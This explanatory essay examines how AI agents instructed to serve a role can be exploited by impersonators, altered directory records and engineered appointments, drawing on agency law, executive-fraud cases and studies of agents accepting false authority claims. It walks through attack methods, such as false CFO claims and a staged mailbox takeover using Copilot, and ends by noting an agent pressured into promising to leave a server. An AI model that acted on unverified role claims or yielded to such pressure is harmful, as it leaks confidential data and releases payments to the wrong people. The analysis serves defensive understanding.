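# Exploiting AI agents that follow roles: impersonation, altered directories and manipulated appointments

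## Roles, the people who hold them, and agents told to serve a role

Organisations often give AI agents instructions that name a role instead of a person. A company might tell its agent: "Every Friday send the cash report to the chief financial officer, and pay what she approves." Dana is chief financial officer (CFO) at the time. In the fifth month Lee replaces her, and nobody rewrites the instruction. Its wording allows the agent either to serve Lee, who now holds the role, or to keep serving Dana, who held it when the company gave the instruction.

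If the agent serves whoever holds the office, an outsider can get the report, and perhaps the money, by claiming to be the CFO, altering the record of who the CFO is, or getting appointed. If the agent keeps serving Dana, most of those tricks no longer help, but it sends confidential figures every week to someone who no longer works there. Secretaries and bank clerks have long faced the same choice. An AI agent may make it unsupervised, and sometimes a technical detail that nobody saw as a choice determines the result.

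A role here is an office or function that stays the same while the people in it change. Its occupant is the person who holds it at a given time, so Dana becomes a former occupant in month five.

### What an agent is, and whom it works for

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. The model produces text, and the software around it supplies tools (to send email, query a database or start a payment), a memory that lasts from one session to the next, and standing instructions that the agent carries out without a person prompting it each time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly describes agents as language models joined to memory, planning and tool use. It also argues that delegating a task means handing over authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. In the Friday example, the company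 has given the agent access to its cash figures, the job of finding the right recipient for them, and the power to move money.

The long-running tasks that Tomašev and colleagues discuss last days or weeks, but the Friday instruction runs until someone cancels it. People resign, retire, go on leave and die, so any instruction that repeats for long enough will still be running after the person it mentions has gone. A human clerk would probably hear about the new CFO in the corridor. The agent has only its instructions, its memory and whatever its tools return, so it will not find out about Lee's arrival unless something prompts it to check.

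Tomašev and colleagues argue that fixed plans are not enough for long or uncertain tasks. They list outside events that should make a delegator reconsider: a changed specification, a cancellation, a resource outage or price rise, a more urgent task, or a security alarm. The list does not include a change in the person the task serves. Such a change is also harder to notice than most of those events, because it doesn't have to break anything. As long as Dana's address accepts mail, the report goes out on time and is logged as a success.

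Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It names three kinds: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the "users" who talk to it. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their position in the conversation, not on who they are. That position largely comes with the channel, since operators typically write the system's configuration and users type into the chat. Being CFO does not come with any channel, so an agent reading an email thread has to find out some other way whether the sender is the CFO.

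In the example, the company is a principal, and it has made the CFO a principal too, but only for payments. An agent can be entirely faithful to "the CFO" and still serve the wrong person. This differs from the principal-agent problem that economists study, in which the person who does the work lets the principal down because he has aims of his own.

### Two readings of "the chief financial officer"

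An agent can read an instruction about a role as referring to whoever holds the role when the agent acts (role-tracking) or to the person who held it when the company gave the instruction (occupant-tracking).

On the first Friday after the change, a role-tracking agent sends the report to Lee and pays the invoices Lee approves. Dana's approval no longer counts, even for an invoice she had been negotiating for weeks. An occupant-tracking agent still sends the report to Dana and pays the invoices she approves. Lee doesn't receive the report, and Lee's approval of an invoice has no effect. The two agents behave identically from month one to month four, so nobody could tell from their ordinary work in that time which policy either of them followed.

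The philosopher Keith Donnellan (1966) drew a closely related distinction in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*. He argued that people use phrases of the form "the so-and-so" in two ways. In the attributive use, the speaker means whoever or whatever fits the phrase. In the referential use, the speaker has a particular person or thing in mind and uses the phrase only to point it out, so a name would do as well. For example, someone who has just found Smith's body and says "Smith's murderer is insane", with no idea who did it, means whoever killed Smith. Someone who says it while watching Jones behave oddly at his trial for the murder means Jones, even if Jones turns out to be innocent.

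Orders work the same way. If a person says "Bring me the book on the table" with a certain book in mind, and that book is lying beside the table, a helper can correctly bring it. But if the speaker has just heard that someone put a book on a prized antique table, only a book on the table will do, and if there is none, nobody can obey the order. Similarly, if the CFO's post is vacant on a Friday, a role-tracking agent has no correct recipient and should stop and ask, whereas an occupant-tracking agent still has Dana as its recipient.

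The company knew that Dana was CFO and even wrote "she", but it may still have meant whoever holds the role. In a similar case from Donnellan's paper, everyone may believe that Jones is the murderer, and a speaker who says "the murderer" may still mean whoever did it, for instance if he argues that anyone who killed in that manner must be insane. On Donnellan's view, how a description is used depends on what the speaker intends on the occasion, while the grammar and the meanings of the words stay the same. He admitted that he had only intuitions to support the claim about grammar and meaning, and left the burden of proof with anyone who disagreed. If he is right, an agent cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the company meant Dana or whoever is CFO.

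The agent can consider the instruction's purpose. The CFO gets the cash report because watching the cash is the CFO's job, so the report should go to Lee. "Refund the chief financial officer for the flight she booked herself" refers to Dana, even after she has left. An agent that applies one fixed policy to every instruction will get one of these wrong.

Donnellan's distinction does not match the two policies exactly, because it concerns whether the speaker has someone in mind, while role-tracking and occupant-tracking differ in when the agent applies the description. A director who doesn't know who the CFO is could say "find out who the CFO is and send her the report every Friday" and mean the same person throughout. This is an attributive use that leads to occupant-tracking. Still, one of Donnellan's examples helps show whom role-tracking can include. Someone who said in 1960 that the Republican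 candidate for president in 1964 would be a conservative used a phrase that turned out to fit Barry Goldwater, yet Donnellan denied that the speaker had been talking about Goldwater. Similarly, on the role-tracking reading, the Friday instruction covers Lee from the first day, though nobody had Lee in mind, and it equally covers anyone else who manages to become CFO by then.

### From a description to an address

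An agent cannot send mail to a description. It has to turn "the CFO" into an address, and it does so in steps:

1. Description. The instruction contains the words "the chief financial officer".
2. Directory entry. The agent looks for those words in a role record, that is, an entry in a staff directory, HR system, register or the agent's own memory that shows who holds a role or how to reach that person.
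3. Named person. The entry lists Dana or, from month five, Lee.
4. Account or address. The directory or a contact list supplies that person's email address or user account.
5. Message. The agent sends the report there.

Directory software stores several of these links separately. In the standard set out in *LDAP* (Sciberras, 2006), a job has its own directory entry, separate from people's entries, and a field called "roleOccupant" connects the two. To replace Dana with Lee, an administrator changes one value in that field. The standard's example is a human resources director's post that two people hold at once. Ping Identity's *roleOccupant*, a documentation page for a commercial directory product, also describes the field as allowing several occupants. Because the field can list several people and is optional, a search for "the CFO" can return two people or nobody.

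The same standard lets a person's own entry carry a title, such as "CEO", but the definition of that field doesn't link it to the entry for the job. In month five, an administrator may put Lee into the CFO's entry and forget to remove the title from Dana's. If two agents then look up the CFO on the same morning, the one that reads the entry for the job will find Lee, and the one that searches people by title will find Dana.

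The attacks target different points in the chain. A role claim is a statement by someone that he holds a role or speaks for the person who does, and an attacker makes a false one in a message. To judge an approval, the agent has to follow the chain backwards from the message to the account that sent it, then to a person, and then to the role. If the agent accepts a message because its writer claims to be the CFO, it skips these steps and checks no record.

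If the directory entry or the contact details have been altered, an agent can perform every step correctly and still reach the attacker. The entry cannot simply be locked, because someone must be able to enter Lee's name. Ping Identity lists the field as modifiable by users, which in a directory means that people and programs can change it if the access rules allow them to. Its protection therefore depends on those rules and on the people they admit.

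In an engineered appointment, an attacker uses deception or pressure to get someone appointed through the organisation's real procedure. Afterwards the directory is accurate, the address is genuine, and the person it belongs to holds the office, at least if the organisation's rules treat such an appointment as valid. An agent could check every link in the chain and find nothing wrong, because the attack happened before the chain begins.

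Occupant-tracking fails for a simpler reason. The agent follows the chain once, in month one, keeps the result and never looks up the entry again. This protects it from tampering with the directory in month three, provided the first lookup was sound, but not from an impostor who writes as Dana with a "new address". The agent also misses the genuine change in month five. This causes a stale-occupant leak, in which information or authority still reaches a former occupant after the role has passed to someone else.

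A developer who has the agent store an email address to save a lookup has chosen occupant-tracking, probably without noticing. Strictly speaking, that agent tracks the address, and organisations reuse both addresses and names. Sciberras's standard includes an identifier for distinguishing things that have had the same name, such as a disbanded battalion and a later one set up under its name. If the company gives Dana's old address to a new employee who is also called Dana, the cash report goes to someone who was never CFO.

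An entry for a job can also hold its own telephone number and postal address, and a company can set up a mailbox that belongs to the job. An agent that stores that mailbox's address will reach Lee in month five without looking anything up, provided that someone has given Lee access and removed Dana's. The mail system then determines who receives the agent's messages, so an attacker would target that system instead of the agent's lookup.

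### Sending information to a role, and taking orders from it

Under the Friday instruction, the CFO receives the report and also gives the agent orders by approving payments. Sending the report to the wrong person discloses information, while accepting approval from the wrong person lets them control what the agent does.

The harm from sending the report to the wrong person depends on what it contains. The disclosure recurs every week and can't be undone once that person has read the report. Taking orders from the wrong person loses money first, but it can also lead to disclosure. If the company has defined the CFO's powers loosely, a false CFO can tell the agent to change its other instructions, including the one about who receives the report. Reading the report gives an impostor authority less directly, though someone who has read six cash reports will sound much more like a CFO. Tomašev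 and colleagues class both an external email and a financial trade as irreversible, and want stricter limits on such tasks than on reversible ones.

They also warn of the "confused deputy", a program with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. The payment half of the example fits that description closely. The agent's access to the bank is valid throughout, so the bank sees a properly authorised payment from the company. The agent makes its mistake one step earlier, when it accepts approval from the wrong person.

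Anthropic's rules for its models help show where a CFO's authority over an agent comes from. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside an email or document as information, and to decide what to do about them based on what its principals have said. Under that rule, an agent acts on an emailed approval only because the company told it to pay what the CFO approves, and it applies that permission to whomever it identifies as CFO. Anthropic also wants its models to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Operators have more freedom with other roles, and may tell the model to trust what users say about their occupation. That seems reasonable for a reference tool used by nurses, but if a company did the same for its payments agent, a user could approve payments just by claiming to be the CFO.

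The mistakes also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. If the report goes to a stranger instead of Lee, Lee will notice that it hasn't arrived, probably within a week. If the directory allows several people to hold a role, the report can go to both Lee and a stranger, and then there is no missing report to notice. A wrongful payment at least appears in the accounts. A company therefore has some reason to let the report go to whoever the directory currently lists, but to require more than a directory entry before a new person's approval can release a payment.

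## What makes someone the holder of a role

An attack on a role-tracking agent succeeds when the agent serves someone who is not the rightful occupant of the role. "Rightful" here means only that the organisation's own rules give that person the role. In most companies the board, or someone the board has authorised, chooses the CFO and sets a starting date. If the board appoints Lee, Lee is CFO from that date, even if nobody updates the directory and half the staff still write to Dana as CFO.

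### Appointment, record and claim

In an ordinary handover the board appoints Lee, an administrator puts Lee in the directory, and Lee begins signing emails as CFO, all within a few days. These are three separate facts (an appointment, a role record and a role claim), and any of them can occur without the others. For any one person, they can disagree in six ways:

| Appointed? | In the record? | Claims the role? | Example |
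|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Lee is CFO and the directory shows it, but Lee is on holiday and has written to nobody. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Lee starts work before anyone updates the directory. |
| Yes | No | No | Lee's term has begun, but Lee has not yet written to anyone and the directory still lists Dana. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Dana has left, but the directory still lists her and she goes on approving invoices. An attacker who has altered the directory is in the same position. |
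| No | Yes | No | Dana has left and says nothing, but the directory still lists her, so the report still reaches her. |
| No | No | Yes | A stranger writes as the CFO, or Dana, removed from both the job and the directory, insists that she still holds it. |

An agent cannot see the first column. If it has only the directory and its mail, it cannot tell Lee on the first morning from a stranger pretending to be CFO, because the directory lists neither. It also cannot tell Dana, dismissed but still listed, from a CFO in good standing. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs evidence of the appointment itself, such as a board minute or a signed letter. Such documents are better evidence than a directory entry, but an attacker can forge them, and after an engineered appointment the documents will be genuine.

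An appointment also depends on earlier appointments. The board can make Lee CFO only if its members are directors, which depends on who elected them, and so on. People rarely trace this chain far in daily business, but it matters when two groups both claim to be the board.

Someone can also hold a role without having a particular power. A real CFO might not be authorized to sell the company's headquarters, so an agent that has correctly identified the CFO still has to determine what the CFO is allowed to order.

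### Outsiders who relied on appearances

Courts have dealt with these mismatches mainly in cases where an outsider did business with the wrong person and the organisation then refused to honour the deal. Lawyers call anyone who acts for another an "agent", but we use "representative" here to avoid confusion with AI agents.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. A representative has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that the principal wants him to act as he does. He has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes he is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, until the outsider can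 no longer reasonably believe that the representative still has actual authority.

Suppose the company dismisses Dana on Monday, and on Tuesday she places an order with a supplier who has taken her orders for years. Her actual authority ended when she received notice, but the supplier has not heard about the dismissal, so the company probably has to pay. If the company had written to the supplier on Monday, it probably would not have to pay. Dana can therefore have authority with one supplier and none with another at the same time.

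English law reached a similar result for a company's internal procedures in *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856). A bank sued a company on a £2,000 bond that two directors had signed under the company's seal. The company replied that its shareholders had never passed the required resolution. Chief Justice Jervis ruled for the bank, holding that outsiders had to read the company's founding deed but did not have to inquire further. The deed allowed borrowing if the shareholders passed a resolution, so the bank could infer that they had. Lawyers call this the indoor management rule. Section 40 of the British *Companies Act 2006* now goes further in one respect, since someone who deals with a company in good faith need not ask whether its constitution limits the directors' powers.

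None of this helps an outsider whose only evidence is the word of the person in front of him. Lord Kitchin (2019) gave the Privy Council's judgment in *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo*, a case from Bermuda. East Asia had three directors and one asset, its shares in an energy company. One director signed an agreement to sell the shares five days before a meeting called to remove him and a colleague from the board. The buyer might never have had to pay, while the two men stood to recover over $500,000 that the energy company supposedly owed them. The buyer had read East Asia's bye-laws and knew that only the board could approve such a sale, but he never saw a resolution and admitted that he had trusted the director who signed.

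The buyer lost because, although the signatory was a director, East Asia had done nothing to suggest that he could sell its only asset alone. A representative cannot create authority by claiming to have it. The indoor management rule did not help the buyer either, because it lets outsiders presume that a company has followed its procedures only when the person they deal with already has actual or apparent authority. Kitchin added that an outsider cannot rely on apparent authority without making the inquiries a reasonable person would have made. That point remains contested, since Hong Kong's highest court had earlier protected outsiders unless their belief in the person's authority was dishonest or irrational. A Malaysian court took the stricter view in a ruling reported by Conventus Law (2018), holding that an outsider must make at least minimum checks. In that case, a public filing would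 have shown the outsider that the man he dealt with was not a director.

### Defective appointments and missing ones

British statutes have long validated the acts of a director whose appointment later turns out to have been defective. In *Morris v Kanssen* (1946), Lord Simonds explained that such a statute applies only if there was a genuine but flawed attempt to appoint the director. Without that attempt, there is no appointment to repair. He said the statute also doesn't cover a director who stays on after his term has expired, or someone who usurps the office from the start.

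Extracts from his judgment published by Tax Management India show how such a situation arises. Cromie and Kanssen were the properly appointed directors of a company formed to lease a London cinema. They fell out, and Cromie planned with a man called Strelitz to get rid of Kanssen, which required making Strelitz a director. Cromie and Strelitz then brought Morris onto the board, and the three allotted themselves 90 new shares. Simonds held that nobody had appointed Strelitz and that Cromie had no valid appointment after the end of 1941. Morris argued that he could at least presume everything was in order, as the bank had in *Turquand*. Simonds rejected this because Morris had acted as a director in the transaction, and directors have a duty to see that the company's transactions are regular.

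Section 161 of the 2006 Act has since changed part of this. It validates the acts of a person acting as a director even if it later turns out that his appointment was defective, that he was disqualified, that he had no right to vote on the matter, or that he had ceased to hold office. The last case covers an expired term, which Simonds had excluded, so someone who dealt with Cromie would have a better case today. Strelitz's acts would probably still fail, since the list does not include people who were never appointed.

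American law has a similar rule for public officials, the de facto officer doctrine. It treats the acts of someone who appears to hold an office as valid, even if his appointment later turns out to be legally flawed. But the office itself must exist. In *Norton v Shelby County* (1886) the US Supreme Court held that a Tennessee county board had never lawfully existed, so the bonds it had issued to pay for railway stock were void. An AI agent could face a similar problem on a smaller scale if someone wrote to it claiming to hold an office that the company had never created.

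The doctrine also has a limit when someone objects in time. In the US Supreme Court's *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard had appealed against a drug conviction before three judges, two of whom had been appointed by an official with no constitutional power to do so. The lower court agreed that the appointments were invalid but upheld the conviction because it considered the judges' acts valid de facto. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision and gave him a new hearing. It reasoned that people would have little incentive to challenge a doubtful appointment if winning changed nothing. The extent of this limit is disputed. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticises a federal judge for treating every act of an improperly appointed official as void.

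### Whether an organisation's own agent may rely on appearances

These rules protect people who relied in good faith on what they could see, and they tend to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily. A company knows whom it has appointed and can tell its suppliers when that changes, but a supplier cannot read the board's minutes, and trade would slow badly if every buyer had to. Kitchin quotes Simonds as saying that the indoor management rule is for those who may assume that a person has authority "just because they cannot know".

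Most of this reasoning does not carry over to a company's own AI agent. The legal rule determines which of two parties should bear a loss, and the agent isn't one of them. If the agent sends the cash report to a stranger, the company suffers whether or not the mistake was reasonable, so a lenient standard for the agent helps only the stranger. An agent inside the company can also often find out who holds a role by querying the HR system or asking someone. In the Bermuda case, an appeal judge said that producing a board resolution would not have been difficult, expensive or slow. Software with access to the right file might retrieve one in a second. Morris, the nearest human parallel, got no benefit from the presumption.

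But even an agent inside the company may not see all of its records. A company may sensibly give its payments agent the staff directory but not the board's minutes. That agent is in much the same position as the bank in *Turquand*, which could read the deed but not the minutes. If the directory is wrong, whoever maintains it is mostly at fault.

The American Law Institute's test for actual authority could serve as a workable standard here, though only by analogy, because it applies to persons and software is not a person. Under this standard, the agent should do what it can reasonably believe the company wants, based on what the company has communicated to it. If the company has told it to use the directory, it can reasonably follow the directory for routine work. It can no longer reasonably do so when the circumstances suggest the company would not want it to, as in the Bermuda case, where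 the transaction was unusual, the person giving the order stood to benefit personally, and there was no sign of a document that would have been easy to produce.

Section 161 and the de facto officer doctrine also settle whether past acts count, so that people can rely on them, whereas the agent has to decide whose instructions to follow next. A court may well hold the company to an order that Dana placed on Tuesday, but the agent should still refuse her instructions on Wednesday if it knows that she has left. Once someone raises a serious doubt about an appointment, the agent has a reason to check before it does anything with serious consequences, even if a court might later validate the result.

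Protecting outsiders makes the agent's own mistakes more expensive for the company. If a false CFO gets the agent to order goods from an innocent supplier, the company may have to pay for them, because it set the agent up to place orders and the supplier had no reason to doubt this one.

### OpenAI's chief executives, 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI changed its chief executive several times within a week in 2023. Suppose it had an agent that was instructed to "report to the CEO" and sent a confidential summary every day.

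On Friday 17 November the board removed Sam Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive with immediate effect. A summary sent that morning should have gone to Altman, and one sent after the announcement should have gone to Murati. If the agent sent one to Altman in the short time between the board's decision and the announcement, that was a mistake only in hindsight.

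On Saturday the summary should again have gone to Murati. Investors were pressing for Altman's return and many people expected it, but he had not been reappointed. Murati was also the correct recipient for most of Sunday 19 November, when Altman went to OpenAI's offices for talks and posted a photograph of himself wearing a guest badge. That night the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. It was still Sunday in San Francisco but already Monday in London, so an agent that stores only the date of an appointment could get the timing of this one wrong.

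On Monday 20 November Shear held the role, although very few people at the company wanted him. Over 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By asking for Altman to be reinstated, they acknowledged that the board had removed him, so an agent that chose him because the staff regarded him as their leader would have been wrong. Microsoft had also announced that Altman was joining it, so a summary sent to him might have gone to someone about to join another company. The agent should have reported to Shear on Monday and through the working day on Tuesday.

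Late on Tuesday evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board, with details still to be settled. It confirmed his return and the new board only on 29 November. Of the six days, Wednesday 22 November is therefore the hardest on which to say who was chief executive. Staff were already celebrating Altman's return, and a directory administrator might reasonably have restored his title that morning. But the agreement was not obviously an appointment, and Shear's own appointment had not clearly ended.

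On Wednesday, the agent should probably have held the summary and asked the board whether Altman's appointment had taken effect, since a daily summary can usually wait a day. If this one couldn't, Shear had the better claim to it, because his was the last appointment the board had clearly completed. The agreement also replaced most of the board, so the agent would first have had to find out which directors could answer its question.

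## How fraudsters impersonate executives to people

Everyone in the dispute at OpenAI was who they claimed to be, and the only uncertainty was which of them held the office. Fraudsters usually impersonate the current chief executive instead, writing to an employee in his name to ask for money. Criminals were doing this to people long before companies had AI agents, so there is a good deal of evidence on how it works and some on what stops it.

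In executive-impersonation fraud, a criminal falsely claims a senior role in an organisation to get money or information from an employee. Police count it under business email compromise, a broader category of payment fraud. The Straits Times' *‘Do it now’* defines that category to include impostors who pose as suppliers, vendors or clients. The category's name is somewhat out of date. Daniel Ng, head of group compliance at the Singapore bank UOB, told the newspaper that the fraud has spread from email to messaging, voice and video. The criminal also doesn't need to break into anyone's email, since he can open a new account under someone else's name.

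Singapore's police recorded 262 cases of business email compromise in the first half of 2026, with losses of S$57.3 million, up from 156 cases and S$19.5 million a year earlier. The average loss rose from about S$125,000 to about S$219,000. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about such fraud in 2024, reporting losses of about $2.8 billion. Both countries' figures include impersonation of suppliers as well as executives, and exclude unreported cases.

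### How the fraud works: the Fideuram case

The attacker must first learn who holds which role, especially who can order a payment and who can carry one out. Much of this is public because companies tend to publicize their executives. The attacker then poses as the senior executive, gives a reason to act quickly and secretly, and often brings in an accomplice who seems to confirm the story.

On 23 February 2026, Paolo Molesini, chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. According to Open's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all’ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), an Italian news report on a Milan court's seizure order, Molesini did not recognise the number. The impostor said he wanted to buy a foreign bank, but had to do it through Fideuram because a leak might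 lead Consob, the Italian market regulator, to block a direct purchase by Intesa. Molesini found this plausible because leaks had sunk a deal involving the insurer Generali some months before.

The story made the payment urgent and gave Molesini a respectable reason not to discuss it. The secrecy probably mattered more to the fraudsters, because almost anyone he consulted at Intesa could have exposed them.

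A caller then posed as a real partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, who had nothing to do with the fraud. Someone had apparently cloned the partner's voice with AI, as La Verità's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* reports, and Adnkronos' *Truffa da 36 milioni di euro su WhatsApp* adds that Molesini knew him. The false lawyer sent a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney that appeared to carry Messina's signature, and the details of the accounts to pay. Companies hire lawyers to check that transactions are in order, so an employee who hears from one may feel that someone has already checked this one.

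Molesini still needed the treasury department to send the money. On the same day, a man posing as Fideuram's chief executive contacted the head of treasury and told him to expect a call from Molesini about urgent and confidential transfers. The real Molesini then called. The head of treasury had now heard the same thing from two apparently independent senior people, but both versions came from the fraudsters.

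If he had checked his caller's identity, he would have confirmed that he was speaking to the chairman. But according to La Verità, Molesini was a non-executive chairman with no operational duties. It would have been more useful to check whether a chairman had the power to order such transfers at all. La Verità says it is still unclear which levels of authorisation the payments passed through.

According to Williams (2026), *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, which also draws on the court order, the first €4.98 million left on the day of the first message. Ten more transfers followed over the next two days, to accounts in Portugal and Hong Kong, for a total of €95.18 million. Then the Portuguese bank warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious.

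Reports differ on how much the bank got back. Gulf News' *AI voice-cloning scam tricks Italian bank into €95 million overseas transfers*, which relies on unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, reports that roughly €53 million was recovered and around €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Williams gives figures that add up to the full amount: €42.565 million returned from Hong Kong, €13.1 million frozen by the authorities in Portugal, and about €39.5 million missing. The €36 million may cover only the money that investigators traced through several countries to two bitcoin wallets, since Open reports a similar amount for that. Molesini, whom nobody accuses of taking part, resigned in March.

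Neither role-tracking nor occupant-tracking would have protected Molesini, because Messina was chief executive at the time and the fraudster used both his name and title. The number Molesini already had for Messina would have been more useful. A message from a new number is a good reason to call the old one, though it doesn't prove fraud, since people do change phones.

### The New York charges, and what AI adds

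US prosecutors describe a very similar sequence in a case they made public on 5 November 2026. They accuse three men of taking more than $129 million from companies in the United States and elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* reports that prosecutors say the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. The defendants are awaiting extradition from Spain and the United Kingdom, and no court has tried them.

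According to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. The group would then call by phone or video, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes his face. They would refer the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom they also impersonated, and the lawyer would order the payment.

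According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), one defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's part, which included language meant to keep employees from talking to their colleagues about the calls. Secrecy was apparently a planned part of this fraud too.

Prosecutors have itemised losses for only six companies, ranging from about $2.7 million to $11.6 million each. Bot Mutiny puts their sum at about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. There were thousands of targets, but without a full count of victims, nobody can work out from these figures how often the approach succeeded.

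Prosecutors also have not explained which tools the group used or how the imitation worked. They allege that the group imitated voices and faces. Their announcement calls the technology "super intelligence", which is simply the government's new term for AI. ACS's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* traces the term to an order from President Trump.

The basic method is older than good voice cloning. La Verità reports that the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost $18.6 million in 2018 after false emails and contact with a supposed lawyer, and that the gaming company Sisal lost €5.5 million to the same scheme the next year. AI mainly weakens a check that employees used to have, which was to hear or see the person, because fraudsters may now be able to fake a video call when an employee asks for one. In the landmark 2024 case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong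 Kong joined a video call with what seemed to be several of the firm's executives, but all of them were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* puts the loss at $25 million.

### Why employees obey, and when they check

Fraudsters posed as the chairman and managing director of a healthcare firm in Singapore in a Microsoft Teams chat with its chief financial officer. They asked her for the firm's financial statements and then for a transfer of S$120,000. One of the firm's directors told The Straits Times that it is hard to refuse when the two most prominent people in a company seem to be asking. The CFO was ready to pay, but the firm's rules required a hand-signed payment slip, which delayed the transfer. She learned of the fraud only when she spoke to the real managing director.

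The rule worked even though she suspected nothing, which is its main advantage over training staff to be sceptical. One firm's escape doesn't show how often such rules succeed, and an anxious employee might get the slip signed without explaining what it is for. At Fideuram, the many official-looking documents gave no protection because the fraudsters had supplied them.

An experiment published in 1966 tested obedience to a claimed role under more controlled conditions. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man whom the nurses did not know telephone 22 hospital wards, say he was a doctor, and tell the nurse on duty to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The researchers had invented the drug and placed harmless pills on the wards, labeled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules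 also forbade nurses to accept such orders by telephone. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to other nurses and nursing students, nearly all said they would refuse.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. A caller again ordered an overdose by telephone, but only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give it. The two main changes were that the nurses knew the drug, Valium, well and were free to talk to colleagues before they acted. Fewer nurses complied even though the caller used the name of a real doctor on the hospital's staff, which should have made the order more believable.

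The samples were small, and because Rank and Jacobson changed several conditions at once, their result can't show which change mattered most. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies. Still, the comparison suggests that obedience to a claimed role depends heavily on whether people understand the request well enough to see that it is wrong, and whether they can ask someone.

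Executive fraud tends to remove both familiarity and the chance to consult colleagues. A secret acquisition is unfamiliar to almost everyone in an accounts department, so the employee has no normal case to compare it with, and the demand for confidentiality stops her from asking anyone else. The fraud therefore resembles Hofling's experiment more than Rank and Jacobson's. An employer can address this without making staff any better at spotting impostors, for example by telling them that no executive will ever ask them to hide a payment from their own manager.

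### A genuine account in the wrong hands

In the examples so far, the fraudsters wrote from their own accounts. Molesini could have noticed the unfamiliar number, and a careful employee can often see that an address is slightly wrong. Checking the number or address doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the executive's real account.

Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes such an attack, staged in 2026 by Barracuda, an email security company. Its testers started from one employee's compromised mailbox. They used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to work out who ran the company and to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style. He clicked the link in the message, which let the testers into his account even though it had multi-factor authentication (a login check that requires more than a password). Copilot then found a $247,500 payment awaiting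 final approval. The testers emailed the finance team from the chief executive's mailbox, asking them to change the bank details, and the team changed them and paid.

Barracuda has an interest in making the threat look serious, and it designed the scenario itself. The demonstration shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often a real finance team would go along with it. Barracuda also concluded that Copilot gave the attackers no new access. It did make them faster, especially at finding out who held which role and which payment was worth redirecting.

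An employee can catch a stranger posing as the chief executive by comparing his number or address with the one on file. That check fails when someone else controls the chief executive's account, so this situation calls for a different one. An AI agent that identifies people by their accounts would accept the message too. The payment in Barracuda's test was also a real one that the team was expecting, so there was no implausible secret deal to arouse suspicion.

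Replying to the email with a question would not have helped either, because the testers had set the mailbox to divert the finance team's replies away from the chief executive. The team needed an independent channel, a way to reach him that did not depend on the message they were checking. Calling a telephone number they already had for him would probably have been enough, and it would also have worked for Molesini.

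## AI agents that accept a claimed role

An AI agent that gets a strange order from the chief executive has fewer ways to judge it than an employee, who may know his voice or remember that he is on a flight. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how agents and chat assistants respond to false claims of identity or authority. All four appeared as preprints, which don't require peer review.

### Why a language model is exposed

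A language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company's standing instructions, user messages, emails the agent opens and notes from its memory all become part of that sequence. The software marks where each piece begins and what kind of channel it came through. But the sender of an email chooses every word in it, including any claim to hold a role and the evidence for that claim.

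Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that the attacker does not control the software that runs the model. That software can label a message by its channel, or check a signature, before the model receives it. The labels leave traces inside the model. Simple classifiers that Leong trained on the internal activity of four open-weight models identified the kind of channel a text came from with at least 97.5% accuracy. Further tests suggested that the classifiers were picking up formatting and phrasing, so the result does not show that a model tracks who actually sent a message.

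Agents are also vulnerable because a model retains information between conversations only if the software saves it and supplies it again. An agent that catches an impostor in one chat may therefore have no record of the incident in the next, and the impostor can try again.

### A changed display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using, and trying to break, a small group of AI agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had long-term memory, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Its owner was the person who had set it up and kept administrative control over it. The agents gave great weight to what their owners said. Under pressure from one researcher, an agent called Ash spent over an hour promising to leave the server, but it dropped the idea as soon as its owner, Chris, told it to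 stay.

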